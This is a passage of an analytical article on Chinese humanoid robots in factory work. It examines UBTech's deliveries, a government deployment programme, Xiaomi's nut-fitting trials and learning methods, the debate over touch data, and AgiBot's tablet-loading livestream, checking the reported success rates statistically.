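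In its annual results, UBTech says that humanoids have officially moved "from field trial to commercial application". A company representative sounded more cautious in June, telling Economic Information Daily that Walkers were in factories for "training" as well as work, mainly to verify their stability, coordination and efficiency. In August, China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) described teams of Walker S robots handling, sorting, assembling and inspecting parts on trial production lines. These accounts are more believable than the announcement because they fit a robot that works at less than half a person's pace.

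UBTech's deliveries are also well behind its ambitions. It aims to produce 10,000 humanoids in 2026, but sold only 921 full-size ones in the first six months. That is about 20 times the roughly 45 it sold in the first half of 2025, as UBTech points out, but 11% fewer than the 1,034 it sold in the second half. Sales may be seasonally higher in the second half of the year, but if UBTech were on course for 10,000, they should have been rising steeply.

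A lack of factory space was probably not the reason. At the end of 2025 UBTech could build more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year, enough for about 3,000 in the first half of 2026. In September it opened another plant in the southern city of Liuzhou, with a stated capacity of more than 10,000 a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026). If the plant ran at that rate from opening day, it would build about 3,000 robots by the end of the year.

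UBTech could still reach its target with robots that never enter a factory. Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026) puts orders for the U1, the company's companion robot, at more than 13,361. UBTech lists the U1 among its full-size humanoids. If the company announces in January that it has built 10,000 humanoids, the number of Walkers will be more informative than the total.

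### From "kung fu mode" to "work mode"

The Chinese government is trying to move more robots from trials into regular work. In June it set a target of 10,000 humanoids as part of a programme to train robots at real workplaces. In its explanation of the programme, the industry ministry calls for a shift from "kung fu mode" to "work mode".

Ten provinces and major cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, must each select at least 20 sites, according to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*. Participating companies owned by the central government must each select at least ten. At every site, the user works with a robot maker or service provider to set measurable goals. The user or an independent body then tests the robot's success rate, efficiency, safety, reliability and economic viability. If the robot passes, the local government or state company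 should deploy it at similar sites.

These tests would supply much of the evidence that order figures don't provide. The form for the participants' work plans includes an example in which robots plug test connectors into battery packs at several hundred volts, a job that exposes workers to electric arcs. The robot must position the connector to within half a millimetre, finish each cycle in 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. A robot that only just met this standard would still fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. The example is a model answer and doesn't bind anyone, but it suggests what the ministry considers good enough. UBTech's 75% in the laboratory, though for a different task, is far below that standard.

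The programme also encourages leasing and payment by results. If a factory pays for each box a robot moves, the maker takes on the risk of a 15-year payback time. A maker that offers such terms without a subsidy must believe its robots will earn back what they cost.

Purchases under the programme are harder to interpret because some buyers may mainly want to please the government. Tian (2026) reported in *From dance to factory floor* that local governments and state-owned companies have to test and deploy robots this year. The ministry also wants provinces to support the effort with special funds and rewards.

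The programme's main target is also weaker than reported. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026), like Tang's article, gave the goal as 10,000 humanoids in commercial use, but the target in the Chinese notice is the capacity to deploy robots on that scale. The form for the work plans also has a box for four-legged robots, so not all the machines need to be humanoids.

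There is little public evidence of progress towards regular work. In October Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, said China had produced more than 40,000 humanoids by the end of June and expected to make over 100,000 in 2026, according to China.org.cn's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026). At that scale, the industry can easily claim the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots, even if most of them are dancing or collecting data. The participants' final reports were due on 30 November, and their work plans had to state how many robots they aimed to deploy by that month, so the ministry should now be able to work out how many are doing the job.

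## How Xiaomi's robots learned to fit nuts in a car factory

Xiaomi makes both electric cars and humanoid robots, so it can test the robots on its own production line. In March 2026 it published a success rate and a cycle time for legged humanoids at one workstation in its car factory. That is more than Unitree disclosed about its factory pilot or UBTech about the Walker S2. Xiaomi's researchers have also described their main methods in papers, so outsiders can follow fairly closely how the robots learned to use their hands.

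At this station, a robot takes self-tapping nuts from a feeder and seats them on both sides of a fixture. (A self-tapping nut cuts its own thread as it goes in.) The robot has 76 seconds, the time between one finished car and the next.

### A nut, a pin and a magnet

The nuts have splines, or lengthwise ridges, on the inside, and each nut ends up at a different angle in the robot's hand. The pin that holds the nut on the fixture is magnetic and pulls on the nut as the robot brings it close. The robot still has to line up the nut with the pin and make sure it is properly seated, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot*.

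Xiaomi's pictures suggest that the robot adjusts a nut that catches, much as a person would feel it catch and wiggle it into place. In some successful attempts the robot places the nut directly, while in others it first turns the nut, shifts it sideways or makes two corrections. A fixed sequence of movements, like the gala routine, would probably succeed only when the nut needed no correction.

The robot places the nuts, but another machine presumably drives them in, since ChinaEVHome's description ends with the nut on its pin and TechNode calls the workplace a loading station. A person could probably seat a few nuts in much less than the 76 seconds allowed and do something else in the time left over. Keeping up with the line therefore doesn't show that the robot works as fast as a person.

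### From camera images to arm movements

The robot's movements come from a vision-language-action model with 4.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026). In one part, a ready-made vision-language model processes the camera images and an instruction in words. The other part uses the result and the joints' current positions to plan the next second of movement in 30 steps.

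The planning part learns from recorded movements, but people do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach around a bottle from the left and half from the right, a network that predicts the average movement will hit the bottle. Xiaomi avoids this with a method called flow matching. In training, the network gets a mixture of a recorded movement a and random noise ε:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

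The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the recorded movement at τ = 1. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. On a working robot, the network starts with pure noise and takes five steps, each covering a fifth of the way in the direction it predicts at that point. Depending on the starting noise, the result can be the left-hand route or the right-hand one, but it is seldom the average of the two.

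Each plan takes 80 milliseconds to compute on a consumer graphics card. The robot would move in jerks if it stopped to wait, so it continues with the old plan while the model computes a new one. The new plan has to begin with the movements the robot is already making, which can lead the network to continue them and ignore the cameras. In a towel-folding test, one version of the model often picked up several layers by mistake and then repeated the same flinging motion instead of taking a new grip.

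Xiaomi's solution was to hide the movements already under way from the later part of the plan, which then has to depend on the images. The robot then folded 1.2 towels a minute, compared with about one for the other versions. Moving without pauses made it slightly less accurate at taking apart Lego models. It gripped the bricks less precisely, and some shot out of the workspace.

People spent 738 hours recording demonstrations for these two tasks by remote-controlling robots, which would take one full-time operator more than four months. These demonstrations taught the robot nothing about handling nuts. The full training set contained about 200 million steps of robot movement, many from public collections, and more than 80 million examples of images with text. The images and text preserved the model's general knowledge, and a version trained without them scored zero on every test of understanding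 pictures.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot that only imitates skilled operators learns little about its own mistakes, because the operators seldom make them, so Xiaomi added reinforcement learning for the factory work. The planning part of the model, the "actor", proposes movements, and a second network, the "critic", learns to estimate how well they will turn out. According to ChinaEVHome, training starts with recorded data and continues with the robot's own attempts in the real world, but the article does not specify the reward or the number of attempts.

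A real robot working day and night at the line's pace could make about 1,140 attempts a day. At that rate, the hundreds of millions of attempts that Unitree ran in simulation for its flip would take centuries. Xiaomi needs far fewer because the model has already learned from demonstrations how to move an arm towards an object and only has to improve on that.

### Correcting a grasp by touch

The published model takes in images, instructions and joint positions, but not touch. Xiaomi's factory system adds touch readings, using a method developed for a five-fingered hand in *TacRefineNet* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Each fingertip has an 11-by-9 grid of pressure sensors about 1.1 mm apart, so every grasp produces five small pressure images.

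An operator first places the hand in the correct grasp, and the system stores the pressure images. When the hand later picks up the object, a network compares the new images with the stored ones and calculates how the wrist should move or turn. The hand then opens, moves and grasps again, up to five times.

The network learned this in a simulator from 156,007 grasps of 15 plates, discs and rods. The simulator gives the wrist's position in each grasp, so any two grasps of the same object can serve as a training example, with one as the current grasp and the other as the target. A thousand grasps of one object therefore provide about a million examples.

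The robot can't feel some errors through its fingertips. If a smooth rod slides along its length, the pressure stays the same, so the network doesn't correct the error. A nut with a round outside would pose a similar problem, because the fingers couldn't feel which way the splines inside were turned. The robot would have to use its cameras or press the nut gently against the pin to find out.

The table shows how often the hand got close enough to the target grasp, for three definitions of "close enough". The objects were clamped in place.

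| Largest error allowed | Familiar objects, simulation | Familiar objects, real hand | New objects, simulation | New objects, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° and 10 mm | 99.5% | 80.7% | 86.9% | 36.7% |
| 5° and 10 mm | 98.9% | 61.3% | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| 5° and 5 mm | 97.2% | 26.0% | 66.8% | 11.7% |

On the real hand, the average error with familiar objects was still about 5 mm after five corrections, which is probably too much for seating a nut on a pin. The factory version must be more accurate, or the rest of the system must compensate for the error. ChinaEVHome calls touch correction one of two core advances behind the nut trial, but it gives no success rate for the station without touch, so it is unclear how much touch contributed.

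### Why flips don't train hands

This table compares Xiaomi's robot with Shehata's dancing G1, which learned by motion tracking. The training data listed for Xiaomi's robot are from the two papers, and the factory version may have used more.

| | Dancing robot | Nut-fitting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Its own state and the reference movement | Camera images, an instruction, joint positions and fingertip pressure |
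| Training data | One 43-second video and about 1.5 billion simulated steps | About 200 million recorded steps, 156,007 simulated grasps and attempts on real robots |
| Feedback in training | How closely it matches the reference | How closely it matches demonstrations, then how its own attempts turn out |
| Feedback during the task | Balance and position | The same, plus the look and feel of the nut |

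The dancing robot's controller can't learn to correct a crooked nut through practice, because it has no inputs for objects. A better simulator wouldn't solve this by itself, but it would help with touch, which needs a more accurate simulation than balance does. Motion tracking transfers well from simulation because balance tolerates small errors. A foot that lands two centimetres off is still on the floor, but a slight error in the simulated rubber or sensor changes a fingertip's whole pressure image. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's tracker kept a real G1 on its feet without extra training, while Wang and colleagues' success rate at the strictest tolerance fell from 97% to 26%.

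Xiaomi's robot also needs to balance, and separate software handles this. One controller computes joint commands in under a millisecond and sorts conflicting goals into four priority levels. A second was trained in simulation to keep the robot upright when something disturbs it, not to fit nuts. It is the part of Xiaomi's system most like Unitree's gala software.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who began building humanoids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, made a related point six weeks before the gala in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). He calls dances and somersaults "humanoid robot theater" because the robots practise them for exactly the floors and walls they will use. He also says they involve no real-time sensing. That claim is too strong for the gala, where lidar helped the robots keep their places, though they did not use it to handle unfamiliar objects.

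### From 90.2% to 98%

In the March trial, robots worked for three hours without a break and seated the nuts correctly on both sides in 90.2% of cycles. By July the success rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode.

| | Robot in March (90.2%) | Robot in July (98%) | Human worker (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed cycle every | 13 minutes | 63 minutes | 127 minutes |
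| Failed cycles per eight-hour shift | 37 | 8 | 4 |
| Success on each side, if the sides fail independently | 95% | 99% | 99.5% |

Reducing failures by four fifths in four months is fast progress. But the robot still fails twice as often as a person, a gap that "one percentage point" understates. eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, has said a laboratory can tolerate thousands of failures while a factory needs consistent success.

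The gap may also not be one point. In March, the robot ran about 142 cycles in three hours, at 76 seconds each, and failed about 14 of them. A robot with a true success rate anywhere from 84% to 94% could easily have produced that result. Christa points out in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that the number of cycles in July is unknown. If that trial also lasted three hours, the robot failed about three times, and its true rate could be anywhere from 94% to well above 99%. Xiaomi would need about 750 cycles, or two full shifts, to distinguish 98% from 99% with reasonable confidence.

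Christa adds that Xiaomi has not explained what counts as an error, or whether the figure includes cycles in which a person helped. This could change the result a lot, because a nut may end up correctly fitted only after a technician straightens it. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot ‘Interns’ Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) raises the same question about the March trial, along with whether partly finished cycles counted.

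If people helped only after a failed cycle and each repair took two minutes, repairs would have taken about 15% of one person's working time in March and 3% in July. That is a large improvement, since supervision cancelled out much of what the Walker S2 could save in the payback calculation. But someone still has to stay close by rather than come once an hour to fix failures, because the next car arrives in 76 seconds.

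Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told CNBC in March that the robots weren't doing "an official job" and were "more like the interns". In August the company presented a new model that had trained in the factory for about four months, but eWeek reports that the robotics business still had no revenue from outside Xiaomi and was working on prototypes and internal tests.

### Soft panels and fabric

In July, Xiaomi also reported success rates of 90% for sorting side panels for the centre console and for folding and returning parts bins. Unlike nuts, the panels are flexible and can change shape when handled. According to TechNode, this panel work was the first time a humanoid had handled flexible parts continuously for a long period in a car factory.

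Robots that fail one time in ten need a lot of help, but the nut station was at about the same level in March. If these tasks improve as quickly, they could reach 98% by the end of the year. They may not improve that fast, because a flexible panel can bend in many more ways than a nut can turn. In March, Xiaomi was also testing robots at a station for fitting front emblems, but neither TechNode nor Christa mentions a result for it in July.

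Fabric is even softer, and Lou Lingtong of Aitu, the sewing technology company, compares handling it to picking up tofu, which deforms under too much force and slips away under too little. Aitu's robots separate pieces of cloth, lift them, lay them flat and align them for sewing. Xinhua reports that three Chinese garment makers, Sunrise Group, Eifini and Chenfeng Group, are testing the robots, which load and unload sewing machines and the presses that bond layers of cloth.

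Aitu reports a 97% success rate in separating one type of fabric and says more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets the quality standard. If the 98% figure covers only pieces that the robot had separated, about 95% of attempts end in a good seam. The sewing machine may have caused some of the bad seams, so the robot's own success rate could be slightly higher.

Lou says that adapting to unfamiliar materials is still a key technical problem. This limits robots more in a garment factory than in Xiaomi's, because a clothing factory may change fabrics every season while a car model may use the same nut for years. Aitu also gives no cycle time with its success rates, so readers can't work out how often a person has to step in. The trials do show that a robot can repeatedly handle limp material if it is always the same kind, which makes Xiaomi's 90% with panels look less like an isolated result.

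### The case against today's humanoids

In September 2025, six months before Xiaomi's first results, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were trying to teach robots manual skill without the necessary data. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded by learning from huge collections of examples, and each built on older technology for capturing and storing what people hear, see or write. But nobody had developed a good way to record touch and play it back.

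People rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. It also has sensors that respond to vibration or stretched skin. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long.

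Brooks also thinks most companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. Their systems convert current sensor readings into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. He also has more relevant experience than most critics, because his previous company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, many of them to factories.

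Xiaomi's results support part of Brooks's argument. He was mainly criticizing Tesla and the American company Figure, which planned to train their humanoids on videos of people at work. Xiaomi added touch, and ChinaEVHome reports that this made the robot more reliable when the light changed or something blocked the cameras' view. Wang and colleagues' method also resembles the planning that Brooks recommends, because the hand has a target grasp and uses touch to get closer to it.

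But the results also suggest that a robot can be useful with a very crude sense of touch. The fingertips in Wang and colleagues' tests have 99 sensors each, about a tenth as many as a person's, and they measure only direct pressure. The woman in the match experiment also managed to light the match eventually with numb fingertips. Being four times slower would be unacceptable in many jobs, but a robot with 76 seconds to seat a few nuts may have time to fumble.

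### How quickly touch data have grown

Brooks was right about the shortage of touch data in 2025. In June 2026, *T-Rex* (2026) introduced 100 hours of recordings from robots. A month later, *Human-Centric Transferable Tactile Pre-Training for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2026) still described existing touch datasets as small and narrow, and called its own 160 hours large.

The collections then grew quickly. In October, *Spark-0* (2026) presented 1,000 hours from gloves that can record a person's hand or fit over a robot's. The same month, *TacClaw-Infinity* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) described more than 10,000 hours, a hundred times as much as *T-Rex* had in June. In November, *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) added 5,000 hours from gloves and remote-controlled hands.

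Zhu and colleagues could collect so much data because they didn't need a robot. They distributed 200 hand-held grippers with cameras and touch sensors to more than 20 organisations, where people used them for everyday tasks in homes, shops and workplaces. Each gripper recorded only about 50 hours on average, so collecting ten times as much data seems quite feasible.

The gripper's design affects the quality of the recordings. In a test, nine blindfolded people could feel about 12 grams of force through Zhu and colleagues' gripper, compared with about 50 grams through an earlier, widely copied design. A person who can't feel a light touch will squeeze too hard, and a robot trained on the recording is likely to do the same.

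Sensors also differ, so recordings from one hand may be useless for another. The November paper trains a single network on three kinds of sensor, which detect touch through changes in electrical resistance, magnetic fields or images of a soft surface. The network also worked with a sensor model that was not used in training. This gives touch data a common format, which is close to what Brooks said was missing.

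### How much touch helps

To test whether robots could manage with cameras alone, Zhu and colleagues trained two existing vision-language-action models, π0.5 and StarVLA, with and without touch. They ran each version on three different two-armed robots, with 50 attempts per task on each robot. The table shows the averages.

| Task | π0.5, cameras only | π0.5 with touch | StarVLA, cameras only | StarVLA with touch |
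|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 86% | 91% | 79% | 77% |
| Sorting bottles by feel | 43% | 88% | 46% | 89% |
| Wiping a vase | 21% | 43% | 13% | 52% |

Touch made hardly any difference to stacking cups, which a camera can follow from start to finish. It roughly doubled the success rate for bottles, although the researchers had chosen a task in which the robot needs touch to tell the bottles apart. Wiping the vase is the most informative case for factory work because it requires steady contact with a curved surface. Touch helped a lot there, but the robots still failed about half the time. Seating a nut probably falls between the cups and the vase, since a camera can guide most of the approach but not the last few millimetres.

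Robots may learn more from cameras than Brooks expects. Xiaomi's next model, described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), learned from more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with hand-held grippers and cameras, without touch data. (The paper lists homes, shops, offices and outdoor spaces as well as industrial sites, although Christa says the recordings came from Xiaomi's own production.) It then learned four difficult manual tasks from an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations each, and succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5. The earlier model needed 338 hours for Lego and 400 for towels. If this carries over to factories, retraining a robot for a new job could become much cheaper, though 75% is far below what a production line needs.

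*Spark-0* falls between the two approaches. Its model trains on touch recordings to improve its understanding of images, and then performs better even on a robot that has only cameras. Touch data could therefore be useful to factories whose robots have simple grippers.

All this makes Brooks's ten-year forecast look too pessimistic about the technology. It would also be wrong about profit if robots from companies such as Aitu paid for themselves in 18 months, as Aitu estimates its own will. Xiaomi has published no costs for its stations, so their profitability is still unknown.

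Brooks's other forecasts are safer. In January 2026 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allowed that it might improve markedly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), he still expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030. His colleague Benjie Holson has proposed test tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand, and a robot could fit nuts profitably for years without being able to do either.

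## AgiBot's wheeled robots on a tablet production line

For six days in June 2026, robots made by AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, loaded tablet computers into test equipment at a factory in Nanchang, in south-eastern China, while anyone could watch online. AgiBot counted 64,828 tasks and reported a success rate of 99.99%. Xiaomi's robots have a 98% success rate at fitting nuts, a harder job, and still fail about once an hour.

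This is the strongest evidence so far that Chinese humanoids can do sustained factory work. The robots worked for days rather than hours, on a customer's production line where mistakes delay orders. The customer, Longcheer, makes devices for brands such as Xiaomi, Samsung and Lenovo. Longcheer isn't entirely neutral, because it also sells equipment for collecting robot training data, but People's Daily Online's *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026) puts that business at no more than 1% of its revenue.

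AgiBot's robot, the Genie G2, is a wheeled humanoid.

### From the conveyor to the test box

Before a tablet leaves the factory, test equipment checks functions such as its sound and radio emissions. A G2 picks the tablet off a moving conveyor, turns, and puts it into a fixture that holds it in place during the test. Afterward, the robot returns a good tablet to the line and leaves a faulty one at a window for staff to collect, according to Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026). The test equipment presumably decides whether a tablet has passed, so the robot only has to put it in the right place.

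The tablets don't always arrive in the same position, so the G2 uses cameras to find them and can cope with shifts of up to a centimetre. It then has to place each tablet to within about a millimetre, for which it also uses force sensors in its arm joints. A method called impedance control makes each arm behave like a spring, giving way when it meets resistance.

This helps if, for example, the arm is a millimetre off and the tablet touches the edge of the fixture. An arm that yields by a millimetre for every newton of force would press with one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. An arm 50 times as stiff would press with 50 newtons, which might crack the screen. The softer arm is also more likely to slide the tablet into place.

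### Four months and 36 hours

AgiBot brought its first G2 to the Nanchang factory in December 2025. The robots worked on a secondary line until March, when they moved to the main one, according to *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, by Zhang (2026) for the news service Yicai. AgiBot says this introduction took four months, but also says it integrated the robots into the production line in 36 hours.

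Both figures can be right, because the shorter one covers only the final set-up on site. AgiBot did much of the preparation on a copy of the line that it built in the simulator Genie Sim 3.0. Such a copy lets engineers check, without stopping production, whether an arm reaches every fixture or what the robot does when a tablet arrives crooked. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) credits the simulator with cutting months of on-site debugging to 36 hours.

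A simulated line contains only the faults its builders think of, so testing in simulation didn't reveal every problem. Zhang reports that engineers from the two companies found and fixed about 60 problems between December and the June livestream. In some cases, a sensor gave a false reading and robots collided. In others, commands got lost because the machines used mismatched communication protocols.

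Later stations took one to two weeks each, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). That is probably the most useful figure for a factory that wants more of the same robots. A factory with a new kind of job should expect closer to four months.

### How many robots, and what is a task?

AgiBot held two livestreams at Longcheer, one of an eight-hour shift on 14 April and one of the six-day run from 23 to 28 June. Its press releases for them don't give the number of robots, but Our Today reports four in April and the Shanghai government reports eight in June.

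| | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | 8 |
| Hours | 8 | 64 |
| Tasks | 2,283 | 64,828 |
| Average time per task for each robot | 50 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Reported failures | None | About 6 |
| Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | 0.13% | 0.02% |

CnTechPost credits a single G2 with all 2,283 tasks in April. One robot could hardly have done that many, because at 18 seconds per task it would complete only 1,600 in eight hours. Yi writes in *Rare marathon livestream proves China's smart factory robot ready to work, dependably* that the camera followed one robot during the broadcast. That may be the source of CnTechPost's mistake.

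The advertised output has the same problem. In its April press release, AGIBOT (2026) gives a cycle time of 19 to 20 seconds and an output of up to 310 tablets an hour. At that pace, one robot handles about 185 an hour, so 310 takes at least two robots, unless one robot can work on two tablets at once.

The number of hours the robots worked in June is also uncertain. The Shanghai government describes the run as "24/7", which would make 144 hours over six days, and The Robot Report's *AGIBOT produces 15,000th robot, marking a milestone in embodied AI deployment* (2026) gives about 100. Zhang says the robots worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., like the rest of the factory, which makes 66 hours. This fits the "more than 64 hours" in AgiBot's June press release (AGIBOT, 2026).

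AgiBot doesn't define a task, but it is probably one tablet's visit to one test station, including loading, unloading and sorting. The robots served four kinds of test, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026), and the line produced 17,625 tablets during the June run, or one for every 3.7 tasks. The number of tasks per tablet may be below four because people handled some of the tablets or because faulty ones skipped their remaining tests.

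A success rate of 99.99% per task then works out at about 99.96% per tablet. At least one task would fail on about one tablet in 2,700, which most factories would accept.

### How many failures, and who fixed them?

In June, a 99.99% success rate over 64,828 tasks would mean six or seven failures, though rounding allows for anywhere from four to nine. The line as a whole had a failure about once every ten hours.

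Zhang describes one of them, from early in the run, when a robot lost contact with its test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The success rate briefly fell to about 99.96%, so AgiBot evidently counted the incident as a failure. One failure in 2,500 tasks gives this rate, and the robots would have completed that many in two and a half hours at the line's average pace.

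The robot reported the fault, switched to another station and was back at work in about two minutes. This is better evidence of useful autonomy than anything in the gala routine, because the robot departed from its normal sequence to keep working after a fault. A person still had to separate the tablets.

AgiBot hasn't published the total number of interventions. A technician could clean a camera or restart a program between tasks without lowering the success rate. Gasgoo also notes that the public material doesn't establish how long the robots take to recover from faults or how many engineers support them.

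In a July press release, AGIBOT (2026) says the robots were down for less than 4% of more than 64 hours of operation. That allows up to two and a half hours of downtime. If each of six failures had stopped the line for two minutes, the downtime would have totaled only 12 minutes. So if the actual downtime was close to the 4% limit, most of it had causes that the success rate doesn't cover.

Sources differ on whether the April shift was perfect. CnTechPost reports no errors in 2,283 tasks. Yi reports "no major failure" and a success rate above 99.5%, which would allow up to 11 failures. AgiBot's website gives "over 99%" in continuous operation, while a newswire copy of the same press release, AGIBOT (2026), gives "over 99.9%". All of these are consistent with a perfect shift, and the percentages may cover a longer period, but "over 99%" is an oddly low figure for a company to publish just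 after a perfect shift. The question matters less now because the June run was 28 times as large and AgiBot admitted to some failures in it.

### Why the robots rarely fail

Tablets are easy to handle because they are flat and rigid, and they look alike, so the robot can practise the same grasp thousands of times. The fixtures stay in the same place. The robot also communicates with the factory's production software and test equipment, so it doesn't have to work out from camera images whether a test has finished.

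The robots also had time to spare in June. At 19 to 20 seconds per task, five or six robots working without a pause could have done everything the eight did. The remaining time was presumably spent waiting for tablets and tests, or lost to downtime. With this slack, a robot with a fault can stop for two minutes without immediately holding up the line.

It also makes the robots' speed harder to judge. Yi reports that 310 tablets an hour matches the output of two human workstations. If two robots produced it, each was as fast as a person, far better than the 30 to 50% that UBTech reported for its Walker S2. But Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics division, told Zhang in June that robots still have to match the pace of human workers while remaining very reliable, and called this "the key problem we still need to solve". Li sees the line every day and had praised the project in April, so his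 caution deserves more weight than the April figure.

A robot that handles tablets reliably will not necessarily be reliable at other jobs. According to Li Long, engineers have to train the robot's AI for every new application. The work in Nanchang shows that the robots can do a narrow job thousands of times and that their makers can find and fix the faults that stop them.

Handling computer chips may be a more demanding test, because a slight vibration can shift the chips in a tray. In November, AgiBot announced that G2s had started loading trays of chips into test machines at a Shanghai factory owned by JCET, a chip packaging company. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026) gives a cycle time under 25 seconds and a success rate of 99.999%.

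To support that rate with 95% confidence, AgiBot would need about 300,000 cycles without a failure. One robot running nonstop at 25 seconds per cycle would take 87 days to complete them. Several robots could finish much sooner, but AgiBot hasn't disclosed how many robots or cycles the rate is based on. For now, the 99.99% figure from Nanchang is better supported.

### Wheels or legs

The wheeled G2 couldn't perform Unitree's gala routine, but it doesn't need those moves to work on a flat factory floor. If it loses power, it stays upright instead of falling onto a worker or an expensive test machine.

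A steady base also makes precise work easier. If a standing robot tilts by a tenth of a degree at the ankles, a hand 1.2 metres above them moves by about two millimetres, twice the error the tablet fixture allows. Legged robots can correct for this movement, and Xiaomi's robots do fit nuts while standing on two legs, but wheeled robots largely avoid the problem. Legs also add parts that can wear out, such as the G1's 12 leg joints.

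A robot at a row of test stations has little need for legs, because it stays within a few metres of the same conveyor. Legs are meant to let a robot go wherever a worker can, including up stairs and over thresholds, which matters on a construction site or in a building with several levels.

AgiBot's own product range also suggests that wheels suit factory work better than legs. The company makes both legged and wheeled humanoids, so it has less reason than most to favour either. In July it presented the A3 Ultra, which has legs, for public venues and service work, while its new industrial robot for heavy loads, the G2 Max, has wheels. Legs will probably become less of a technical risk as walking improves, but they still won't help a robot pack tablets.

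### Could an ordinary robot arm do this?

Our Today exaggerates when it calls the tablet job "technically impossible" for programmed automation. Gasgoo notes that automated loading and unloading is not new in smartphone testing, because the work is repetitive and follows a fixed process. AgiBot acknowledges in its June press release that traditional automation remains highly effective for fast, standardised work.

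AgiBot's better argument is that the G2 adapts quickly when products change. According to Yi, when a factory switches to a new tablet, a conventional arm often needs new tooling and lengthy reprogramming, which may stop the line for days. AgiBot says a G2 needs no custom tooling, can learn a new model in under four hours, and reuses 95% of the equipment. Calibrating it to its surroundings takes as little as five minutes, according to Our Today, or 15, according to Yi.

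The value of a faster changeover depends on how often the product changes. If a conventional arm takes three 11-hour working days to change over and the G2 takes four hours, the G2 saves 29 hours each time. In a factory that works 3,300 hours a year, that is less than 1% of working time with one new model a year, and the factory would probably be better off with whichever machine is faster or cheaper. With one new model a month, the saving is more than 10%.

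This comparison still makes the G2 look somewhat better than it should, because a factory can also buy a conventional arm with cameras, force sensors and software that learns. Much of the G2's flexibility comes from these features rather than its human-like shape. Its body also lets it work at a station designed for a person and move to another one. Longcheer's robot used that ability when its test equipment stopped responding, and Gasgoo reports that one G2 can serve several lines at JCET. If a robot stays at the same station for months, two arms bolted to a table might do just as well.

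AgiBot's livestream figures cover tasks and tablets but not changes of model, so they don't show how well the robots handle a new product. The best test would be to switch products on camera and time how long the robots take to return to 99.99%. Lens Technology, which makes phone screens and other parts, could supply such evidence. It plans to use dozens of G2s to test smartphones, which change often, but it has not yet published long-term operating data.

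Li Long describes the relationship between conventional arms and humanoids as "synergy" rather than substitution, which sounds diplomatic but fits the changeover arithmetic.

### The seat-belt line

Xinhua reports that another G2 cut screw threads into holes in an aluminium seat-belt part in "as little as" 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. Xinhua describes this as an efficiency gain of roughly one third.

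Xinhua attributes the seat-belt robot to a company called PIABOT Robotics, while Gasgoo describes what appears to be the same project as the work of AgiBot's Genie G2 at a Joyson Safety plant. They are almost certainly the same robot. Gasgoo's *PIA Automation's G2 Robot rolls off mass production line* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of PIA Automation, a maker of factory equipment, builds G2s in Wuxi. It also cites the same 2,283 tasks without an error that CnTechPost attributes to AgiBot at Longcheer. AgiBot names PIA Automation as a partner in its industrial projects, and PIA Automation seems to have either built or installed the seat-belt robot.

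The sources also differ on its speed. Gasgoo gives 12.97 seconds as the fastest cycle and 15.28 as the average. A factory's output depends on the average, which works out to about 18% more parts per hour than at the original pace. That is still a good result, since most humanoids with published figures are slower than people.

However, the robot's success rate was about 99%, so at its average pace it would fail 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If a person had to spend two minutes on each failure, that would take 38 minutes, nearly half of the roughly 85 minutes of work that the robot's higher speed saves per shift. The robot would still replace most of a worker's labour at that station, but someone would have to stay nearby.

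### From eight robots to a hundred

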